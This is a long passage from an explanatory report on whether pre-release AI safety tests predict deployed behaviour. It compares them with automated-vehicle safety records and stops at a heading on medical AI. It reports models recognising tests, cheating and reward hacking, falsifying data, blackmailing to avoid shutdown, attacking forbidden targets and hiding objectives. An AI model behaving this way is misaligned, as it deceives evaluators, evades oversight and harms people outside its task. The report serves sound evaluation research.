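The most direct check is to write down what a test predicts, release the model and count what happens. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write another. Automated graders then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about having used a tool, first in these simulated replies and later in the released model's real ones. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026.

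OpenAI's older tests reuse conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. When the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, these tests predicted the direction correctly in 7 of 13 cases, about as often as chance. The deployment simulation was right in 12 of the 13. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the simulation's estimates of the rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5.

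The simulation did less well against a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in only 11 of 20 categories and no better on average, although it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed a lot. It badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real software, and they expect to reduce these differences.

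Outsiders can't easily repeat the exercise, because the conversations are private. With a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In a companion post, OpenAI reports that the public data worked worst for technical and agentic misbehaviour. This kind of misbehaviour occurs when a model uses software tools with little supervision, as a medical research system would for much of its work.

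### Models that recognise a test

Older tests may predict badly partly because models can recognize them as tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of tests and of real and simulated conversations and asked it to classify them. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the test records as tests, depending on the type of test, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones. It relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

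GPT-5.2 sometimes considers whether it is being tested without being asked. In about 10,000 runs of tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer's wishes), it wrote in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test 27% of the time, compared with 0.018% of the time in real conversations. Other models that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise.

Developers now report evaluation awareness in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. *I think you're testing me* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and told its testers so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from Apollo Research, an independent group that had three days to test the model in six environments. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1% of runs, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same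 reasoning setting. At Astra's highest reasoning setting, the figure was 50.6%.

In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction, because Astra often recognised the tests and there was little time.

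A model that recognises a test may still be behaving well for other reasons. OpenAI used the simulation method on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and Astra received 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, the difference was about 57%, so the awareness that the models put in writing doesn't explain the improvement. But a model may recognise a test without writing it down, and OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Astra could also sometimes underperform on purpose or avoid detection when instructed to. The news site Transformer raised the concern that Astra might be behaving well in order to pass, which OpenAI's figures can't rule out.

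Awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. AISI published its findings on 28 September, a few weeks after the model's release.

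All the targets were simulated, and Astra's reasoning often mentioned that they might be. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that the target is fake, the 12% rate overstates the danger. AISI is running further experiments to find out whether it does. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their real surroundings as simulated before they broke the rules. A model that is careful only when it thinks the target is real could therefore still attack a real one by mistake.

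### Audits with a planted flaw

None of these studies measures how many unsafe systems a test would miss, because nobody knows for certain which of the models were unsafe. A blind audit avoids this problem by starting with a model with a known flaw.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a hidden objective in a model. Its researchers trained the model to pursue high scores from a reward model, the program that grades answers during training, by exploiting that program's errors. They trained it to exploit 47 errors and found that it also exploited five others, which showed that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of tricks. They also trained it never to reveal why it behaved this way. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model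 and had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not find it.

Three of the four teams found the flaw, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. One failure in four attempts is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%, and all four teams examined the same model with the same flaw. The result does suggest that access matters a great deal, because the team that failed could only converse with the model. Some hospitals and regulators may have no more access than that to the systems they use or oversee.

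### Training on the test

When a model fails a safety test, the obvious remedy is to train it on similar cases until it passes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report trying this at Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid a shutdown. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a very similar temptation. Average misbehaviour across three test scenarios fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to 3% when the examples also included good reasons for resisting, and to 1% with about three times as much of this material.

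Misbehaviour did not fall on separate automated audits, which covered other situations. A developer that looked only at the first test would believe it had nearly solved the problem. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. In the residual-risk formula, the training raises the tests' miss rate and leaves the prior risk almost unchanged.

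Another kind of training worked better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. These looked nothing like the test, where the AI itself has to act. Yet training on them reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as the largest set of test-like examples did, using one twenty-eighth of the material, and also improved the audit results.

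The experiments used older models and an older version of Anthropic's audit, so the exact numbers may not carry over. But Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some training that resembled the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

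An outsider who sees a good test score should ask whether the developer trained on anything similar. OpenAI built some of its Astra tests after training had finished, so Astra can't have been trained on those tests, though it may have been trained on similar material. In one test, the model runs into a barrier such as a denied login. Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%.

### How often models cheat

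Reward hacking, or cheating, means satisfying the checks on a task without doing what the task was for. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example from the testing company Gray Swan, in which an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

In December 2026 Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, based on 25 scenarios with five repeats of each variant. The rates differed very widely between models.

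| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The models all faced the same scenarios, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. The ranking is therefore fairly good evidence about which models cheat more, but it is less useful for predicting how often a given model will cheat in a given job. Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so 0.8% could mean that Astra cheats about once in 125 runs in every scenario. It could also mean that Astra cheats in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24, in which case anyone whose work resembles that scenario could expect a rate much higher than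 0.8%.

Most of these tasks have low stakes. Cawley (2026) argues in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that cheating on them points to larger problems elsewhere. This is plausible, but a ranking on ordinary tasks can't confirm it.

The cheating rate also depends on the kind of task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. In its cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. CyberScoop reports that when users challenged the models about cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time.

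Testers can easily miss cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 records individually. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. An earlier review by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark. NIST's figure is a share of all logs, not just passes, but even as a share of all runs, Kouremetis's figure is still about 15%, some 50 times as high. The models and conditions also differed, and NIST had warned that its method could miss cases.

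The strictest instructions not to cheat cut the models' cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) improves the count by planting shortcuts in ordinary programming tasks, so that software can detect when a model takes one. The count is reliable for the planted shortcuts, but not for those that nobody thought of.

### Rare failures and large numbers

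A low failure rate can still produce many failures. Participants in Gray Swan's public red-teaming made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts, or 157,308, succeeded. In OpenAI's simulation using its own staff's tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags, or one for every 1,600 tasks. In one case, it extracted a password-like key from a running service and used it without asking. At that rate, a million tasks a day would produce about 630 serious flags a day.

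For the worst kinds of failure, testers usually see none at all, and they have to work out how much that proves. Suppose that each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The table shows what this requires and how many failures a system used 100 million times a day could still produce.

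| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 1 |

None of Astra's 54,218 simulated tasks reached the highest severity level, at which a model acts on a broader harmful plan, but the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 18,000. Apollo saw no falsified data in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, but the true rate there could still be as high as 1 in 6,700. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

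Real tests usually prove less than the rule suggests. If the graders catch only half of all failures, testers need twice as many clean runs for the same bound. Repeated runs of the same scenario are also not independent. Suppose a model passes 25 scenarios 20 times each. The 500 runs rule out an average failure rate above 0.6% across those 25 scenarios. For a new scenario of the same kind, the effective sample size is closer to 25 than to 500, and the bound is about 12%. If the model recognises the tests and behaves differently in them, no number of clean runs can establish an upper bound on its failure rate in real use.

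Testers can sometimes use fewer runs by concentrating on dangerous situations and correcting for this afterwards, an approach Williams and colleagues suggest for future work. For example, if a failure could happen only in the 1% of conversations that concern viruses, testers could rule out an overall rate of 1 in 1 million with 30,000 clean runs on that topic instead of 3 million across all topics. This approach requires testers to know in advance which situations are dangerous.

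### When the safety argument is wrong

Suppose that a developer calculates a very low risk of catastrophe from its tests. The calculation holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small risks, the chance of a mistake in the argument can matter more than the number it produces. Their main example was the fear that a new particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, might destroy the Earth. The total risk has two parts:

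total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Say the calculation gives a risk of 1 in 10,000, the argument has a 2% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 5% if it is.

(0.0001 × 0.98) + (0.05 × 0.02) ≈ 0.0011, or about 1 in 900

About nine-tenths of this risk comes from the possibility of a flaw. Even if the developer ran many more tests and lowered its calculated figure to 1 in a million, the total risk would fall only to about 1 in 1,000.

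Assuming a 2% chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from two leading journals, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

"Probing the Improbable" recommends assessing an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. In an AI safety case, the theory might be that systems behave in use as they do in tests, the model would be the choice of test scenarios, and the calculations would include the software that scores the answers. If each is 99% likely to hold up, the whole argument is 97% likely to. Calculation errors do happen. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a medical test because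 the company had misconfigured the test. The error had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but a system card contains dozens of such results.

One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues answer that when an estimate is already close to zero, nearly every alternative is higher. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no amount of work could be enough. They reply that a second argument helps if it is independent of the first. In the example, two independent arguments, each with a 2% chance of a flaw, would both be flawed once in 2,500 times, and the total risk would fall from 1 in 900 to about 1 in 8,300. Two test suites that a model recognises equally well would not count as independent.

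The calculation depends on the risk if the developer's safety argument is flawed, which nobody can measure. If that risk is 0.1% instead of 5%, the total is about 1 in 8,500, close to the developer's own figure. Someone who thinks powerful AI is probably safe anyway can therefore accept the reasoning and hardly change their mind. The reasoning also matters much less when the stated risk is already high. If a medical research company's tests leave a risk of 6.6%, a 2% chance of a flaw barely changes it. The calculation is mainly a reason to distrust any developer that claims a very small risk.

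### Problems that tests have caught

Safety tests have also found serious problems, some of them before release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly in alignment tests. The habit of using a browser as a calculator first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later found that their simulation would have revealed it before release. They knew of no other new form of misalignment in the period they studied.

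AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity test. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs with seven models and found 19 such actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It based the simulated exercises it later gave to Astra on cases of this kind.

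OpenAI also built a test based on an incident in which its own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The test posed very hard cybersecurity problems, with an easier but forbidden target planted nearby. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the test covered only two planted targets and doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit.

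The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 18 cases found in capability tests. Many of the incidents it lists involved deception, but no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. This is good news for a developer that watches its system closely after release.

Safety tests have value, but a list of the problems they have caught can't show what share they missed. If testers have found 18 problems, the total might be 20 or 200, and the remaining risk would be very different in each case.

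### How fast the tests are improving

In the earlier example, where a year of work cut the tests' miss rate from 60% to 20%, waiting was the better choice if an unsafe system would do more than about 23 times as much harm as the delay. If the miss rate fell only to 50%, the unsafe system would have to do more than about 100 times as much harm. No study has yet measured how miss rates for frontier systems change from year to year.

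There is some indirect evidence of rapid progress. When the OpenAI team simulated work with software tools, another model at first mistook the simulation for the real record only 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the simulator more information, such as the original code, this rose to 49.5%, almost as good as it can get, since a judge that couldn't tell the difference would be wrong half the time. (In the later tests of Astra, it was 42.6%.)

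Repairs may be getting better too. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude, working as an automated researcher, had found fixes for all 10 alignment failures it was given. The best fixes also worked on tests Claude had not seen during its search, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on test-like cases did not carry over to unseen tests.

Other trends are flat or point the other way. AISI measured cheating rates of 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% for three successive OpenAI models, with a margin of error of about three percentage points on 475 runs each. In a month-long competition that Gray Swan (2025) ran with AISI, attackers succeeded in about 3.4% of 1.8 million attempts, not much more than the recent 2.8%, although the models and targets were different. Models have also become better at recognising tests, and their written reasoning has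 become less informative. OpenAI expects that if its models keep getting harder to monitor, it will soon be much less confident that its present methods can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

A finished system doesn't get better at recognising tests while its developer waits, so a year of work on better tests should reduce the uncertainty about it. But if an industry builds a more capable model every few months, its tests could improve every year and still fall behind the models. The evidence therefore supports holding back a particular system more than it supports carrying on in the hope that tests will have caught up by the next one.

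Researchers could measure progress directly by repeating blind audits every year, planting flaws the same way each time. About 25 flawed models a year would usually be enough to detect a fall in the miss rate from 60% to 20%. By the 3/*n* rule, auditors who found the flaw in 15 models out of 15 could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in five planted flaws. Planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training, so the true miss rate could be higher.

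## The record of automated vehicles

Automated cars are the best-measured test of the claim that waiting for safer technology costs lives. Their safety can be compared with that of human drivers. In the United States, 39,345 people died on the roads in 2024, about 108 a day or 1.20 deaths for every 100 million miles driven, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. Companies have also chosen different times to launch, and some of the results are now known.

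### RAND's forecast

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND asked when regulators should allow the sale of automated cars. They compared allowing sales once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates yearly road deaths with and without automated cars. Nobody knew how fast these cars would improve or how quickly people would buy them, so the user sets both as assumptions, along with growth in travel, the safety of ordinary cars and whether owners can upgrade cars already on the road. Running the model with hundreds of combinations of these assumptions shows which policy does well across many possible futures and under what conditions it would fail.

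Across 500 scenarios, launching early saved more lives in most cases in the short term and in every case in the long term, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, the main report, allows that deaths would sometimes be about equal, but puts the cost of waiting at over half a million lives in the worst cases. (Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said that he had no influence on the work.)

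In one scenario, automated cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles driven after 40 years, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. If the cars go on sale in 2040 instead, when they are nearly perfect, they reach 80% of miles in 30 years but save only 580,000 lives.

A much cruder calculation shows where the difference comes from. It assumes that human drivers would kill 37,000 people every year and that adoption and safety both improve linearly. Its totals are lower than RAND's, mainly because it assumes no growth in travel, but the ratio between the first two rows is almost the same as RAND's.

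| Launch | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 2020 at 10% safer, reaching 90% by 2035 | 780,000 |
| 2040 at 90% safer | 400,000 |
| 2020 at 10% safer, with no improvement until an upgrade to 90% in 2040 | 680,000 |
| 2020 at 10% safer, with no improvement ever | 89,000 |
| 2025 at 90% safer | 800,000 |

Cars that are 10% safer save few lives by themselves. Launching them early helps because it gives people time to adopt the technology and, in RAND's account, because the cars learn from the miles they drive. If the cars never improved, waiting until 2040 for much safer ones would save over four times as many lives. If developers could make the cars 90% safer by 2025 without selling any, waiting those five years would cause no extra deaths. Kalra and Groves recognised that fast progress without widespread use would close the gap between launching early and waiting, but thought such progress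 implausible.

In every scenario of RAND's model, the user sets the pace of adoption, so a terrible crash doesn't slow it unless the user decides that it should. Running more scenarios doesn't remove this limitation. Kalra warned that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the whole industry, and concluded that the right launch point was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In the crude calculation, if a backlash postponed sales until 2055, when the cars were 90% safer, they would save only about 100,000 lives by 2070. Launching early would be worse than waiting until 2040 if the chance of such a backlash were above about 56%.

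### What Waymo's cars have done

Driverless cars arrived as taxis that companies own and run in a few cities, rather than as cars that consumers could buy from 2020, as in RAND's scenario. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo. They now drive over 4 million miles a week, or about one in every 16,000 miles that Americans drive.

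Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The intervals below are calculated from its published counts, assuming the human rate is known exactly.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
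| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

These counts include crashes that other drivers caused. The reduction was largest at intersections, where the cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles. It was 48% for front-to-rear collisions.

The pattern has been fairly stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two earlier peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers. In the first, which covered 7.1 million miles, the researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had. In the second, which covered 56.7 million miles, they divided crashes into 11 types and again found the largest improvement at intersections. They also reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

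This record doesn't match the assumptions behind the 10% policy. Waymo's cars were already far safer than human drivers, at least by this measure, after driving a tiny fraction of the miles that RAND's early launch would have provided. The reduction in injury crashes then rose only from 80% to 82% while the mileage grew almost fortyfold. Waymo also moved into harder areas and changed its comparison method during that time, so the cars may have improved more than these figures suggest. Still, Waymo seems to have achieved a large safety gain before widespread use, which RAND thought implausible. This took 11 years of development, much of it on public roads with a person ready to take over.

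Waymo cites RAND's simulation to explain why it doesn't wait for perfect cars, but it also doesn't launch at the first sign of an advantage over human drivers. It prepares a safety case and expands city by city, which means it can still stop.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, made its own comparison, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 64 such crashes across about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. With so few crashes, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 75%.

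The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may partly reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes people would report. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but its figure covers more serious crashes and more recent miles.

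Human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes, so any comparison has to correct for them. Waymo does this by raising the official human crash rate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Analysts also have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the first rate would make them look twice as dangerous as they are.

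Some of Waymo's cars travel empty, which can lower its rate of injury crashes because there are no passengers to hurt. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that 31 crashes in the IIHS study involved a Waymo with nobody inside. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes in which they deployed fell by as much as injury crashes did.

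A more basic objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive drivers cover, so researchers can't easily calculate their crash rate. But Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's cars with drivers of the newest vehicles, who have fewer claims than average. Across 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers.

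The figures also provide little evidence about other kinds of driving. The main comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Critics cited by Quartz point out that the cars stay on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and they want more independent studies. Even IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage, and it couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said that the federal reporting system wasn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

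### Deaths are still too rare to compare

The strongest argument for automated cars is that they could prevent deaths, but deaths are much harder to measure than injuries. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The calculation applies the 3/*n* rule to miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

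In June 2026, Waymo was within about a million miles per city of that figure, and it has since passed it. At the 2024 death rate, 250 million miles would be enough. But the calculation holds only if no one has died, and at least two people have died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of another Waymo, and a second car then hit him.

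Neither Waymo appears to have caused its crash, but the human death rate also includes deaths for which the surviving driver wasn't to blame. With two deaths, the same method requires about 525 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that in the autumn of 2027 if nobody else died. The national rate is an imperfect benchmark because it covers driving on freeways and country roads, which these cars mostly didn't use.

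Showing that the cars were safer would take longer. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet with a true death rate 20% below the human one would need 11 billion miles for a good chance of proving it. At Waymo's current pace, that would take more than 50 years. A much larger improvement would show up sooner. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistical test of deaths, and it reports them together with serious injuries. Its total of three such crashes may rise because it leaves out cases for which it hasn't obtained a police report.

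Simulation can fill some of the gap. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are the company's own simulations of one city's crashes, and they can't reveal new kinds of crash that only automated cars would cause.

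Even a long record combines miles from many versions of the software. An update released last month has far fewer miles behind it than the fleet as a whole, and if it introduced a rare fault, the miles driven on earlier versions would make the vehicles look safer than they are.

### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The car's safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was looking at her phone.

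Uber had tested its software on public roads with people ready to intervene, and they often had to. According to internal documents that *The New York Times* obtained, the company was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions in Arizona. Waymo reported about 5,600 miles between interventions in California, although the two companies counted them differently. Some months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

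The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier movements each time it reclassified her. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also built in a one-second delay before emergency braking to prevent false alarms, and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while their software was driving. The Board blamed the safety driver's inattention and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing causes.

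Several safeguards failed together because they all depended on one person paying attention. Either a second test of the software or a second person in the car would have helped.

Uber stopped testing immediately and closed its Arizona programme two months later. It resumed on a small scale in Pittsburgh in December 2018, then sold its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, in 2020. Toyota and Nvidia also paused their tests. Waymo carried on, and in 2020 it opened its driverless service in the Phoenix area, where the crash had happened.

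### The crash that ended Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had a stronger claim to have checked its cars. They had driven more than a million miles without anyone at the wheel, and Cruise reported that they had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers. In August 2023 California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at all hours.

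Independent evidence was less favourable. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used public reports covering about a million driverless miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise in San Francisco, and found a higher crash rate for Cruise. Both samples were too small to provide evidence about rare, severe failures.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran her over. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began pulling over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. A human driver might also have hit her, but would probably have realised that she was under the car.

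A count of collisions per mile can't test for this kind of failure. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) lists the crash among events that eroded public trust and argues for independent testing of how cars behave around other people. It also warns that a fixed list of scenarios isn't enough, because developers need an unbiased estimate of the overall crash rate.

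Cruise then made matters much worse by failing to tell regulators clearly that the car had dragged her. California suspended the company's permits three weeks after the crash, saying it had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars to change the software. Its chief executive resigned in November. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to a federal investigation. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion.

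The industry survived the crash, although Kalra had feared that a crash might bring it down. Waymo kept its permits, continued operating in San Francisco and expanded to other cities. Regulators could distinguish between the companies partly because each had its own permits and crash record.

### Whether the slower developer deployed more

By 2026 Waymo had driven more than 271 million driverless miles, and neither Uber nor Cruise had an automated fleet of its own. This might suggest that patience won. Waymo spent 11 years in development before it opened a driverless service, while Cruise, founded in 2013, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, about a year before Waymo did. Cruise's head start there did not keep Waymo out, so the case gives little support to the idea that deploying first shuts out rivals in this market.

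But Waymo was also the first of the three to offer the public driverless rides anywhere. It started earlier, had Google's money and may have had better engineers. Caution alone doesn't guarantee success. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, had no comparable crash, but it closed in 2022 because its owners no longer wanted to pay for technology that was years from making a profit.

Three or four companies are too few to establish how much waiting is worth. But their records show that a developer can lose far more time to a bad failure than another year of tests would have taken, and that hiding the failure can add to the loss. RAND's model leaves out this loss. One company that had enough money to wait started more slowly and still deployed more in the end.

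### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Even the worst car crash kills a limited number of people, and everyone else can learn from it, so RAND could compare policies by adding up deaths. In its example, launching early saved about 520,000 more lives than waiting until 2040. If the early launch had carried a 1 in 650 chance of killing everyone in the United States, the expected deaths would have cancelled that gain. Cars pose no such risk, but critics of early deployment think a highly capable AI system might.

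Crashes are also easy to count. Engineers noticed that early airbags were killing some of the people they hit, so they redesigned the airbags. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that airbags killed 320 people up to the start of 2009 and saved about 50,000 lives between 1975 and 2017. But if an AI system gave bad medical advice to millions of people, or helped one of them make a pathogen, there might be no report that anyone could trace back to the system.

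Most of what an AI system does has no equivalent of the human death rate per mile. A hospital could compare an AI system's diagnoses with those of doctors, but nobody has a baseline for a system that runs a whole research laboratory or for the chance that it deceives its operators, so "10% safer" has no clear meaning in those cases.

Finally, Waymo owns its cars and can correct all of them at once. Carscoops linked its report to a June 2026 recall over the cars' failure to recognise closed freeways. Because all the cars run the same software, they can also fail together. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many of them stopped in the road, and Waymo suspended the service. An AI company has similar control only over a system it runs on its own servers.

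## The record of AI in medicine

Advocates of early deployment usually point to the lives AI could save in medicine. Waymo controls all its cars, but medical AI reaches patients through thousands of hospitals and clinics that each decide how to use it. Doctors have had some of these tools for years, and researchers have compared a few of them with ordinary care. Most of the studies counted diagnoses, errors or alerts, and very few were large enough to show whether fewer patients died.

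### A sepsis alert that spread before outsiders tested it

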